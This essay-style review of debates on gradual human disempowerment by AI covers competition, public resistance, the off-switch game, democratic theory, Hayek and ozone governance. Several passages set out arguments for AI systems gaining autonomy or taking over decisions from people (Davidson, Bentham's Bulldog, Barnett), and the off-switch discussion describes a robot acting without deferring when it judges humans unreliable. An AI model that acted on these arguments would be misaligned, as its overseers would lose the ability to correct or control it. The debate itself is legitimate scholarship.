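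People who try to keep control might also lose to competitors who don't. Suppose two rival organisations have equally capable AI systems. One organisation's leaders tell their AI to make it as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other's leaders ask for the same thing, but add the condition that they must still be in charge. If only the more powerful organisation survives, it will probably be the one without that condition.

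This example assumes that only one organisation can survive and that keeping people in charge is expensive. If either assumption is false, the cautious leaders can keep their positions. Handing over decisions also doesn't mean losing control if the owners can still decide how to spend the profits.

One of the paper's authors, commenting on the review, is not certain that personal AI representatives would fail. This author thinks the answer depends mainly on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. But they might also race to commit themselves to threats, or reject a complicated power-sharing agreement because they fear it would eventually leave their side powerless.

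The same author compares humans to monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a human city. Some monkeys have honest human representatives, who can see what is happening but cannot create wealth as well as humans who work only for themselves, and who become a small constituency. Developers keep bidding for the forest and the government taxes it, so even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then they run out of money paying rent.

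In the story, the monkeys lose because many humans work for no monkey. Greenblatt's premise rules out the equivalent, AIs that work for no person. If every AI serves some person, a person owns whatever it earns. The worst likely result is then that a few people own nearly everything, which would be terrible for everyone else but would not end all human influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion, that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans.

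Duvenaud is not convinced that ownership would protect anyone. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to others. Although the precedent is imperfect because those others were also human, it shows that owning the old economy does not guarantee a share in the new one. Duvenaud also doubts that a small group of unproductive owners could count on keeping their property in a vast machine economy. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep even a small share forever.

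He also puts the probability that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. This estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. In the future he considers most likely, gradual disempowerment is only partly complete when AI alignment fails or a faster takeover happens.

### Whether people would put up with it

Greenblatt grants that the pressures exist but doubts that they would defeat self-interested people with good AI advice. The social theorist Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would not stay so passive. He examines the gradual disempowerment paper together with a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In his reading, both include only positive feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely, and leave out negative feedback,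 in which people notice what is happening and push back.

Workers have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Screenwriters in the United States went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

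He also expects countries to develop differently. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party has strong control over China's economy. So he finds it unlikely that all of them would end up in the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Jedlička proposes the "social singularity", the point at which the expectation of advanced AI provokes reactions strong enough to redirect its development or use. This could happen before the technology arrives. In a bank run, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A prediction about AI could instead turn out false because people believed it and acted to prevent the outcome.

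This is a strong criticism of the forecast. Steering capacity consists of noticing problems and acting on them, so a scenario that leaves this out assumes part of its conclusion. But some of the precedents also support the point about implicit influence. The screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios still needed them. The Luddites had much less, and the government sent in troops. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

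Not everyone on the other side expects a peaceful decline. A year before Jedlička's paper, Duvenaud had predicted that AI would give people more time and better tools for protest. He argued that if 30 or 40 percent of people had no work to go to, a state that tolerated civil disobedience as much as states do today would collapse. In this version, resistance helps bring about the loss of political freedom, because governments would respond by restricting civil disobedience. They would lose little by doing so, since they would no longer need people to travel freely to work.

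Both men therefore expect conflict, but Duvenaud expects the public to lose. Jedlička does not claim to know how such conflicts would end, and he accepts that a government might suppress a revolt and permanently settle its society's path. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. If the paper is right about implicit influence, protests that came so late would have far less effect, because institutions would need people less.

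## The case for judging a society by its outcomes instead

Anyone who urges people to keep their influence over society must either expect them to use it acceptably well or think it worth having even if they use it badly. People who judge a society by its outcomes doubt both. They value the power to steer only for the good it brings about, so they think a society that steers badly might be better off without it.

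### Flawed people and aligned machines

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that Kulveit and colleagues simply assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better on every count, so it could be a "grave mistake" not to hand over control. Once such AI exists, he thinks, leaving the big decisions to people would be like leaving them to a ten-year-old. He is content for AI to make nearly all decisions, provided there is strong evidence that it is deeply aligned, because he cares about whether the decisions are good for people, or what people would have wanted.

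Davidson also claims that a handover could increase people's "effective control" of their situation. This fits the account of control as reliably achieving one's goals, since a capable and faithful AI would achieve more of them than people could alone. But control in that sense also includes setting new goals when the old ones fail. A control theorist would not object if people could still give the AI different goals, since they would only have delegated work. Otherwise, people would be stuck with the goals they had at the handover.

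Jan Kulveit, replying under the essay, asked whom the aligned AI would serve. If a government's AI systems serve the state in general, officials will end up rubber-stamping the AI's decisions. If they serve a particular person, such as the president, a republic turns into a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and adjust the AI's goals. The question is fair, but officials who can still adjust those goals have not yet given up control.

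He also relies on steering when he suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later, because the process would be slow enough for people to understand it and respond. This is plausible only while people are still able to respond competently.

### What the power to reverse is worth

An example with invented numbers helps separate people's competence from the quality of what they are judging. Suppose a society is considering a large new arrangement, such as letting an AI system run its economic policy. The arrangement has a 0.6 probability of being good, with a value of 10, and a 0.4 probability of being bad, with a value of −20. If nobody can undo it, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

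Now suppose people can reverse the arrangement after seeing how it works, which returns them to where they started, at 0. They reverse a bad arrangement with probability *b* and mistakenly reverse a good one with probability *m*. The arrangement is bad 40 percent of the time, and reversing it then gains 20, which adds 8*b* on average. It is good 60 percent of the time, and reversing it then loses 10, which subtracts 6*m*. Being able to steer therefore changes the expected outcome by 8*b* − 6*m*.

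| | *b* | *m* | Steering adds | Value of the arrangement with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judges | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| People tossing a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Bad judges | 0.2 | 0.6 | −2 | −4 |

The bad judges support Davidson's point, since they would be better off unable to interfere. But they undo good arrangements three times as often as bad ones, and would do better by flipping a coin. With these odds, steering does harm only if *b* is less than three quarters of *m*, so ordinary fallibility is not enough to support the objection.

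The objection gets stronger as the arrangement becomes more trustworthy. If the arrangement has a 95 percent chance of being good, steering adds only *b* − 9.5*m*, and even the good judges do slightly worse by steering (0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05), because they have few bad arrangements left to catch and each mistake still loses 10. So the case for handing over depends at least as much on how sure anyone can be of the AI as on how badly people judge. The example also leaves out the harm done before a reversal, the harm from fighting over it, and the chance that people would find something better than what they had before.

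Nobody knows the real values of *b* and *m*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Democracy* reports considerable evidence that citizens of large democracies are ill-informed about politics and often reason to protect their political identity. It also reports that well-functioning democracies protect basic rights better, and that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. These findings are all about human governments, so they are only indirect evidence about how people compare with a very capable AI.

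Groups can also judge much better or worse than their members. Condorcet proved that if voters choose independently between two options, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 10,000 voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if each voter is right 51 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time if each is right 49 percent of the time. Real voters influence one another, and voters who all consulted the same AI would tend to make the same mistakes, so the theorem probably overstates their accuracy as a group. It still suggests that *b* and *m* depend heavily on people's sources of information, and AI could improve or ruin those sources.

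### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied the same trade-off between one person and one robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. If *U* is the action's worth to her and π(*U*) is the probability that she lets it go ahead, the robot's reason to wait is

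Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The first term is the expected result of leaving the decision to her. The second is the best result the robot could get alone, either by acting or by switching itself off, which is worth 0.

If the person is rational, she allows exactly the actions that are good for her, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If she stops the robot, it can infer that the action was bad, so it prefers to be stopped. This holds even if the robot is very confident in its plan.

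People make mistakes, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π′(*U*) is how quickly the person's willingness to allow an action rises as the action gets better, which is a loose measure of her rationality. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot is unsure and her choices follow what is good for her, it should wait for her decision. As her choices become more random, the reason to wait weakens and can become a reason not to wait. In that case, the robot should act without asking if it expects the action to be good, and switch itself off if it expects the action to be bad.

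In the example above, the arrangement was worth −2 if nobody could reverse it and −4 if bad judges could, but not adopting it was worth 0. The prospect of people steering badly was therefore a reason to refuse the arrangement, not a reason to make it irreversible. Anyone arguing for making it irreversible has to show first that it is worth adopting.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) changes the off-switch game so that the person and the AI may each see only part of the situation. A rational AI can always defer to a rational person who is fully informed. But if the AI observes everything the person observes, it has no incentive to defer, even if the person makes no mistakes. Between these cases, giving the person more information can, counterintuitively, make the AI defer less.

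This seems to weaken the case for human steering, because AI systems may soon know more than citizens about almost any question of policy. Citizens would still know some things first-hand, such as how a policy has affected their street or whether they can live with it. An AI whose goal was to serve them would have a reason to defer to them where this knowledge mattered, but perhaps not elsewhere.

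Both games assume that the AI is trying to do what is best for the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the two players could, at the extreme, represent the human race and all AI systems together. At that scale, this assumption is what is in dispute, and the human race does not have one set of preferences for an AI to serve. The AI also relies on its own estimate of how badly humans judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent that is overconfident in its own evaluations will be difficult to correct.

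### Outcomes for more than humans

Davidson's standard is still what is good for people, but the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) uses a wider one in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He argues that AI could become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and quick enough to handle very rapid change. He adds that past societies committed grave wrongs without recognising them, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first that did not. His examples of wrongs we may be overlooking are the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about, and the possible mistreatment of digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers and could one day vastly outnumber humans.

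An obvious compromise is to leave people in charge and let AI advise them, which would raise *b* and lower *m*. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this would be enough, because people rarely take expert testimony on moral questions seriously and often fail to act on their own moral beliefs. This is one of the main points the two sides disagree on. If people would listen to good advice, society could get most of the gains from a handover without one.

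He also answers the complaint that a handover would disenfranchise humans. If digital minds are morally important, he argues, human rule would disenfranchise far more beings. Humans could keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources elsewhere, while AI decided how to use the rest of the universe. Bales imagined a similarly divided galaxy as a case of disenfranchisement, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks humans would care much less about what they had lost there than about what happens near Earth.

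Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, rejects the focus on humans altogether. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans lose most of their share of wealth and authority but keep their rights and live alongside AI systems. His precedent for the peaceful kind is the landed aristocracy, which Duvenaud used as a warning. Barnett points out that many individual aristocrats still prospered, because new industrial wealth did not come at their expense.

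Barnett's moral premise is that it does not matter what a mind is made of. We let children grow up, become powerful and pursue goals their parents dislike, and he sees no reason to treat an AI differently if it has the kind of mind that would entitle a human to freedom. He asks readers to imagine people who are genetically engineered only to serve their parents and whose preferences are forcibly rewritten when they stray. Most people would find this horrifying, and he thinks people who discuss alignment often propose the same thing for AI.

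This is a serious objection to valuing human control as such. It depends on AI systems having morally important minds, which Barnett thinks likely and others doubt. It also depends heavily on the transition being peaceful, which for Barnett rules out AI systems taking humanity's wealth or subverting its legal system. When a commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues asked what would hold much more capable AI systems to such terms, Barnett answered that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society, and the law protects us anyway. The law does so partly because others need the same protection and could one day be in our place. It isn't clear that this would be true of AI systems and humans.

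Barnett accepts that society should extend freedoms to AI cautiously and step by step. A commenter replying to him under *A reflection on the posts I have written* argues that even someone who thinks an AI takeover might be good has a reason to pause first, because some AI characters and some ways of setting up the world would make a good result more likely. People can pause or go step by step only if they keep their steering capacity at least until the last step.

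### Whether self-government has worth of its own

One reply is that people should govern themselves even if something else would govern them better. Social and legal arrangements shape each person's life, so anyone who wants to control her own life needs an equal voice in them. On this view, a people has a right to make some bad decisions, just as an individual may waste her own money.

The *Democracy* entry points out that if being free means living under arrangements one has chosen, those who lose a vote are not free, and only unanimous decisions would leave everyone free. The right to make mistakes also covers a group's own affairs, but appealing to it is much less persuasive when the mistakes harm animals, future people or digital minds, the victims Bentham's Bulldog has in mind.

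Some philosophers therefore defend democracy on other grounds. Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, denies that democracy's value lies in self-government or in giving people what they want, and argues from social equality instead. On his account, political decisions direct the use of force, and people with more power over force have a higher status than the rest, so equals must share that power equally. This is a strong objection to a small group ruling through AI, but a weaker one to an AI that nobody controls, because all humans would be equally powerless under it. The AI would have more power than they do, but whether that is objectionable depends on whether people can have a lower social status than an AI. *Democracy and Social Equality* disputes the whole approach, arguing that unequal political power is not necessarily connected with social inequality.

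The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) makes an argument that seems to transfer better. He argues that people are biased and often wrong about their own and others' interests, and that they have a fundamental interest in being able to see that society treats them as equals. When they disagree about how to live together, only an equal say lets everyone see this. An AI might weigh everybody's interests with perfect fairness, but citizens would have to trust that it was doing so.

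*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* offers another reason to object to rule by a superior AI. Individuals could still act well under it, but a people could not build up a record of shared moral achievements, such as abolishing slavery. However, the freedom that makes such achievements possible also allowed societies to establish slavery, and it would be hard to tell the victims that abolition was worth their suffering.

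The example above gives a sense of how strong these arguments would have to be. If self-government is worth *v* in itself, the power to reverse the arrangement adds 8*b* − 6*m* + *v*. The bad judges are better off with that power only if *v* exceeds 2, a fifth of the value of a good arrangement, which is a modest requirement. But someone who prefers a steerable society however much worse its results are needs *v* to outweigh any difference in results. Few democratic theorists go that far, and most accept that results count for something.

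Some philosophers think *v* is zero. Richard Arneson argues that power over other people can be justified only by how well it protects their interests or rights. Voters have power over one another too, so on his view their power needs the same justification as a king's.

### Certifying good outcomes

Even if results are the right standard, another reply is to ask how anyone would know whether they are good. John Stuart Mill argued that rulers take more people's interests into account when more people share political power. John Dewey thought that even experts who know how to solve a problem need the public to tell them where the problem lies. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because politicians there have reasons to respond to the hungry.

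These are reasons to think that an unsteerable society would tend to get worse without anybody in charge realising it. But the outcome theorist can accept them all, because they are arguments about results. She can also say that they support a right to complain more than a right to decide. An aligned AI could constantly ask people in detail how they are and, unlike Sen's politicians, would not need the threat of an election to make it care.

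But people first have to find out whether the AI does care. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence of this before any handover, such as consistent good behaviour when an AI could get away with misbehaving, or research that reveals its motives directly. He also wants AI systems to run something smaller well, such as a company, and then to advise on high-stakes decisions for some time before making all of them. These sensible conditions require people who can look at the results and refuse to go further, so the outcome-based case for a handover depends on humans steering until the handover.

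Moral competence is harder to test than honesty or skill. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. Once a system's philosophical ability was established, he would ask the system whether it had found objective moral truths or merely conclusions it likes. But he also stresses that philosophers have not agreed on the questions that matter most, so there are no accepted answers to check a system against. If a system recommended something most people found appalling, its testers could not easily tell whether the system or the people were mistaken.

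If people can object, a wrong certificate isn't final, though the objectors may be wrong too, as the bad judges show. How much that is worth depends on how much uncertainty there is and whether the choice can wait, which are separate questions from whether people judge well.

### Rule by the wise

Plato thought most people lacked the talent for politics and wanted philosophers to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls rule by those who know better "epistocracy". He thinks democrats need a clearer answer to the prospect of wiser rulers than they have, though he doesn't consider that prospect fatal to democracy. Critics of a handover to AI can argue that anyone who accepts it because AI would be wiser must also accept rule by any human elite that is wise enough, and that many past elites have thought themselves wise enough to rule.

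Someone who judges a society by its outcomes can accept the principle but deny that it has ever applied. Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, takes a similar position on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He agrees with Plato that philosopher kings would rule better than a democracy, and with Aristotle that none are available. He adds that epistocracy need not mean rule by a few. Mill, for example, would have given every rational adult at least one vote and better-educated people more.

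Plato's argument for rule by philosopher kings poses little threat to democracy while no such rulers exist, but AI makes it more pressing because somebody might build one. According to *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, do not apply to rule by AI. One standard objection is that any test of expertise tends to select people from similar backgrounds, whose shared biases make them govern badly for everyone else, but an AI has no social class or family fortune to protect.

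However, a company or government that made the ruling AI and could retrain it would itself be the elite, and it would also have had the largest part in testing whether the AI was wise. Bentham's Bulldog takes the danger of such power grabs seriously and suggests that an international project could build the AI, or that several different AI systems could rule only where they reach some kind of consensus. Both would help, although systems trained on similar data could agree on the same mistake.

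The comparison with epistocracy weakens the inference from "this ruler seems wise" to "we no longer need a way to remove it". Past elites also convinced their supporters, and the people harmed by an elite's mistakes were often not the ones who had judged its wisdom. The comparison doesn't refute the outcome-based view, because a truly wise and benevolent ruler, human or machine, would produce good results.

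## The case against steering society from any centre

Unlike people who argue about whether the public, an elite or a machine should rule, some liberals think nobody has to set society's course. They think a free society's direction results from millions of separate decisions, and that appointing someone to steer it would destroy much of what makes it work. If they are right, the control-based definition rests on a mistake, since people cannot lose an ability to steer society that they never had.

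### Knowledge that no single mind has

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for this view in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If one mind knew every resource, every technique and everything people wanted, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic. But this knowledge exists only in scattered, often contradictory pieces held by different people. Everybody plans, so the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for all or many people should each plan for themselves. Hayek thinks the answer depends mainly on which arrangement uses more of the existing knowledge.

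A group of experts might handle scientific knowledge well, though someone would have to choose the experts. But people also know things about their own time and place. A shipper, for example, earns his living by knowing which vessels are about to sail half-empty. Hayek thinks such facts cannot reach a central planner in usable form, because they change daily and because statisticians have to lump together items whose differences in location or quality may decide what someone should do. He concludes that the decision has to stay with the "man on the spot".

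That man still needs to know something about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer is the price system. In his example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises and users economise, without needing to know why. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise, so people economise on those too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know the cause and nobody has given an order. For Hayek, the problem is how to use more resources than any one mind could control, and so how to do without "conscious control".

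Better computers would not obviously change this. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) grants that putting data into a formula should be easy enough, but says the hard part is finding out the particular facts. AI systems in every workshop could now report many of those facts, which weakens the argument. But the facts include how much each person wants one thing compared with another, which people often discover only when they have to choose and pay.

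### Changing an order that nobody made

Hayek extends the argument from markets to society in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. He distinguishes a made order, such as an army drawn up for battle, from a grown or spontaneous order, such as a language. Somebody arranges a made order for a purpose, whereas a spontaneous order forms when people follow some common rules while adapting to their own circumstances. Families, firms and governments are organisations with purposes, but the society that contains them has no purpose of its own.

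Relying on a spontaneous order involves a trade-off. A chemist cannot build a crystal by placing atoms one at a time, but she can create the conditions in which they arrange themselves. If she does, she controls only the crystal's general character. Hayek thinks the same holds for society. People can influence its general shape by changing some of the rules, but they cannot choose the details.

Hayek therefore allows reformers to revise general rules but not to add specific commands. Each person uses what he knows to balance many actions against one another, and a command fixes one of these actions on the basis of different knowledge. If an official orders one factory to keep using as much tin as before, other users have to save more, and the official does not know what they will give up. In his Nobel lecture, Hayek says reformers should act like a gardener, who provides good conditions for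 growth, rather than a craftsman, who shapes every part of his work.

Hayek's view still leaves a society room to steer itself. He admits that people can follow rules and still produce disorder, as they would if everyone's rule were to kill or flee from any stranger. He also admits that people may have to be made to obey some rules, because each person would gain by ignoring them even though everyone's success depends on them. Econlib's *F.A. Hayek* adds that judge-made law, which also develops spontaneously, may come to favour a ruling elite, and that deliberate legislation may then be the only practicable remedy. People in Hayek's society can therefore notice that their rules work badly and change them, which is a large part of the capacity to steer, but they have no common goal and no power to order one another towards one.

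Hayek's case is weaker on the question of whom the order serves. He compares government to the maintenance squad of a factory, which keeps the machinery running while the operators, and ultimately the buyers of the products, determine what it is used for. When he wrote, the operators and buyers were all human. If people came to do only 2 percent of all spending, as in the earlier example of a vast machine economy, prices would still pass on information about tin perfectly well, but the factory would mostly make products for AI-run businesses. Hayek explains how order can arise without a centre, but he does not show that it would keep serving people who had stopped taking part in it.

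### Losing a control that nobody had

Chin and colleagues note a blunter objection, that humanity cannot lose control because it never had any. They cite the engineer Edward A. Lee, who finds it absurd in *Are We Losing Control?* (Lee, 2021) to suppose that 7.8 billion people collectively control anything. He compares steering technology to driving while the road network changes with every turn.

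For most of his forty years as an engineer, Lee believed that the software he wrote was purely the result of his own decisions. He now calls this belief "digital creationism" and compares engineers to agents of mutation in Darwinian evolution. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, who observed that every fishing boat in Brittany is a copy of another and that builders never copy one that sank on its first voyages, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Existing tools and users' tastes select software in much the same way, and Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. Even if all technologists behaved ethically, he says, bad outcomes could still occur. This is close to the idea of structural misalignment, but Lee denies that there was any control to lose.

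But Lee thinks people can still nudge the process through laws and education, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. If so, people have some ability to steer society, which they could lose. His claim is true only of complete control by a single agent. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree and as relative to a goal. On this view, humanity may have had no control over which apps teenagers like but a good deal over whether CFCs kept thinning the ozone layer.

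In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen responds to the gradual disempowerment paper by asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He argues that one person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals, so people are safe because others don't collude enough to exploit them. He expects that AI systems won't collude enough either, since Chinese and American systems are unlikely to conspire and many people will own them. He considers lasting checks and balances by far the more likely result.

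In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz replies that although no single body was ever in control, human preferences and decisions, unequally weighted, have mainly shaped what happened. When institutions failed people badly enough, people could change or replace them. He adds that the danger does not require collusion, because each firm can hand over one more decision to AI just to keep up with its rivals. This seems right, and the argument holds even if Cowen is right about control, because it depends on institutions needing people, not on anyone being in charge. Mowshowitz also expects many AI systems to act on their own with no real owner, which Cowen does not expect and which is much harder to establish.

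### Preventing lock-in with a stronger centre

The philosopher Will MacAskill fears a time when the values that govern people's actions stop changing. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this could happen in two very different ways, which is a problem for people who want to keep society's options open. A ruler with fixed values might take over the world, or competition might slowly make the fittest values the most common, without anyone ruling.

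MacAskill wants institutions that restrain competition, to guard against the slow route. He suggests international norms against any country becoming too populous, and ideally a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which people work out what is good before taking irreversible steps. He recognises a "lock-in paradox", because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in.

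Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger. A body strong enough to limit competition among nations could also impose its own values on all of them, which would be lock-in by takeover. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than under competition alone, but he offers no estimate. The danger depends heavily on the body's powers, since a treaty organisation that can forbid one chemical is a much smaller threat than one that can decide how fast cultures may change.

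Hanson also doubts MacAskill's argument that AI systems would keep their values fixed because they could live forever. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any individual, but their values often change. Hanson distrusts central steering, but he does not expect society to do well without it either, since Cowen and Mowshowitz both describe him as worried about where cultural evolution is heading.

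### Competition that nobody can leave alone

The case for some joint power starts from the worry that competition can lead everyone to an outcome nobody wants, as happens to the firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model. Mowshowitz expects the same at every level, from individuals to governments, unless something actively coordinates them.

Mowshowitz remarks that the problem is especially bad for anarchists who reject, on principle, every collective method of steering the future. They may dislike where society is heading as much as anyone, but all they can do is abstain, which puts them at a competitive disadvantage. This does not apply to Hayek, who accepted enforced rules, but it applies to some extent to the world as a whole, since rival countries have no common legislature. Mowshowitz offers no good solution and says all the known options seem horrible.

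The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general reason for joint power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", a world with weak preventive policing, weak global governance, and many actors with diverse motives. Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also on Overcoming Bias, quotes Bostrom's thought experiment in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might then have to ban glass, metal or electricity. Bostrom also considers weapons that give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, and profitable processes with disastrous side effects for the whole world.

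Bostrom thinks a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far stronger policing and global governance, with states watching people closely enough to stop almost any dangerous act in time. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* warns against overstating this view. Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious person could, for instance, start a pandemic that kills billions. More generally, he says surveillance and global governance would protect against many vulnerabilities, and that the strength of this reason for them is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He also says they have downsides.

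Invented numbers can help weigh Hanson's concern against this. If the hypothesis has a 10 percent chance of being true, and global surveillance would prevent the devastation half the time, surveillance lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. If surveillance also had more than a 5 percent chance of turning into permanent tyranny, and the tyranny would be as bad as the devastation, people would be safer without it. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to settle the matter.

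How intrusive central control must be also depends on the kind of danger. To stop people making bombs from household materials, a government would have to watch households. If the danger is a profitable process with global side effects that only a few factories use, governments mainly have to agree with one another.

### How governments banned CFCs

CFCs were a danger of this more manageable kind. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases, used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which cut production and, after revisions, ended nearly all of it. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

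No world government forced them to, and an example with invented numbers helps explain how that is possible. Suppose ten countries each gain 3 units of benefit from using a harmful chemical, and each country's use does 1 unit of harm to every country, including itself. If all ten use it, each gains 3 and loses 10. But a country that stops alone gives up 3 and saves itself only 1, so it keeps using the chemical.

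Now suppose some countries agree to a ban and refuse some trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.3 for each country that does so. With six members, an outsider loses 1.8, which is less than the 2 it gains by continuing to use the chemical, so it stays out. With seven, it loses 2.1, so it joins, and so do the others. If a substitute reduces the gain from using the chemical from 3 to 2, four members are enough. The example ignores what members lose by refusing trade, but the Protocol had the same elements. It barred members from trading CFCs with non-members, a fund helped poorer countries with their costs, and manufacturers were developing substitutes.

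Governments also kept the ability to correct the arrangement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The scientists found the problem by sampling the air, without any surveillance of households.

The phase-out of CFCs is good evidence that people can correct their course together without a central ruler, but it doesn't show how often they can do so. A small number of companies made CFCs, the substitutes were affordable, and anyone with the right instruments could measure the damage. Governments have had much less success limiting carbon dioxide, and the use of AI is probably harder to observe from outside than either gas.

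### Power to direct, to refuse, to leave and to repair

The ozone case suggests a middle position of giving up the power to set society's direction but keeping the powers to veto, exit and repair.

| Power | What it allows | What a liberal order already has | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Choosing a destination and ordering people towards it | Very little, except in war or emergency | Planners lack the knowledge |
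| Veto | Stopping a proposed act | Courts, constitutions, elections | Drift happens without a proposal |
| Exit | Leaving an arrangement | Freedom to change jobs, suppliers or countries | Nobody can leave the atmosphere |
| Repair | Changing rules that work badly | Legislation | Most laws stop at the border |

Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), came close to this position. He wanted a postwar federation of states, with an authority whose powers would be "mainly of a negative kind". It could block restrictive economic measures and restrain states from harming their neighbours, but not tell them how to use their resources. The Montreal Protocol roughly fits, because it forbids certain chemicals and leaves refrigerator makers to find substitutes. Hayek accepted that limits on power would sometimes prevent good uses of it too.

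The power to veto is not enough against gradual disempowerment. People lose influence through hiring and purchasing decisions that nobody votes on, so they have nothing to veto until someone makes a rule. Repair is better suited to this problem. For example, a tax on each automated task is a general rule that applies to every firm without prescribing what society should become. A follower of Hayek could accept it in principle but might doubt that legislators would know the right rate. Most liberal countries can already pass such a tax. Whether their governments respond to citizens enough to do so is an empirical question, and a country that acted alone might lose business to others.

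Vetoes can also stop a group from fixing problems. Suppose ten countries must decide on a stricter rule, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing. The rule passes 35 percent of the time if every country has a veto, but 99 percent of the time if seven votes are enough. Under the Montreal Protocol, when members cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds those who voted against it. New chemicals require an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, and a country may withdraw from the treaty after giving notice.

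An authority that can only forbid things could still end up directing people, because if it can forbid anything, it can forbid every option but one. A narrow scope, such as a fixed list of chemicals, protects people from this, as do rules that apply to everyone alike.

### Tools that also serve central rule

Chin and colleagues mention the philosopher Sven Nyholm's observation that self-control is usually good, while control over other people, as in slavery, is not. Collective steering involves both, because a majority that changes society's course controls itself and the people who voted against the change. Exit and free debate are of little use to a would-be ruler, who would find binding majorities, inspections and trade sanctions more useful. These are the tools that made the CFC ban last or that a stricter ban would need.

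Hayek wanted his federal authority to be very powerful in enforcing common rules but unable to use that power for anything else, and he thought a constitution could achieve this. Hanson's objection implies that the constitution might fail once the power existed, and the risk grows with how much enforcement a ban needs. Air samples were enough to detect CFC-11, but a worldwide limit on training the largest AI models would probably need inspectors in data centres. If dangerous models could run on ordinary computers, governments would have to monitor ordinary people.

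The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some idea of what a more intrusive ban is like. Under the treaty, international inspectors check nuclear sites in most countries. It has probably slowed the spread of the bomb. It also recognises five states as nuclear powers, while the other members have promised never to become one.

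## Whether a society can be correctable as an AI system can
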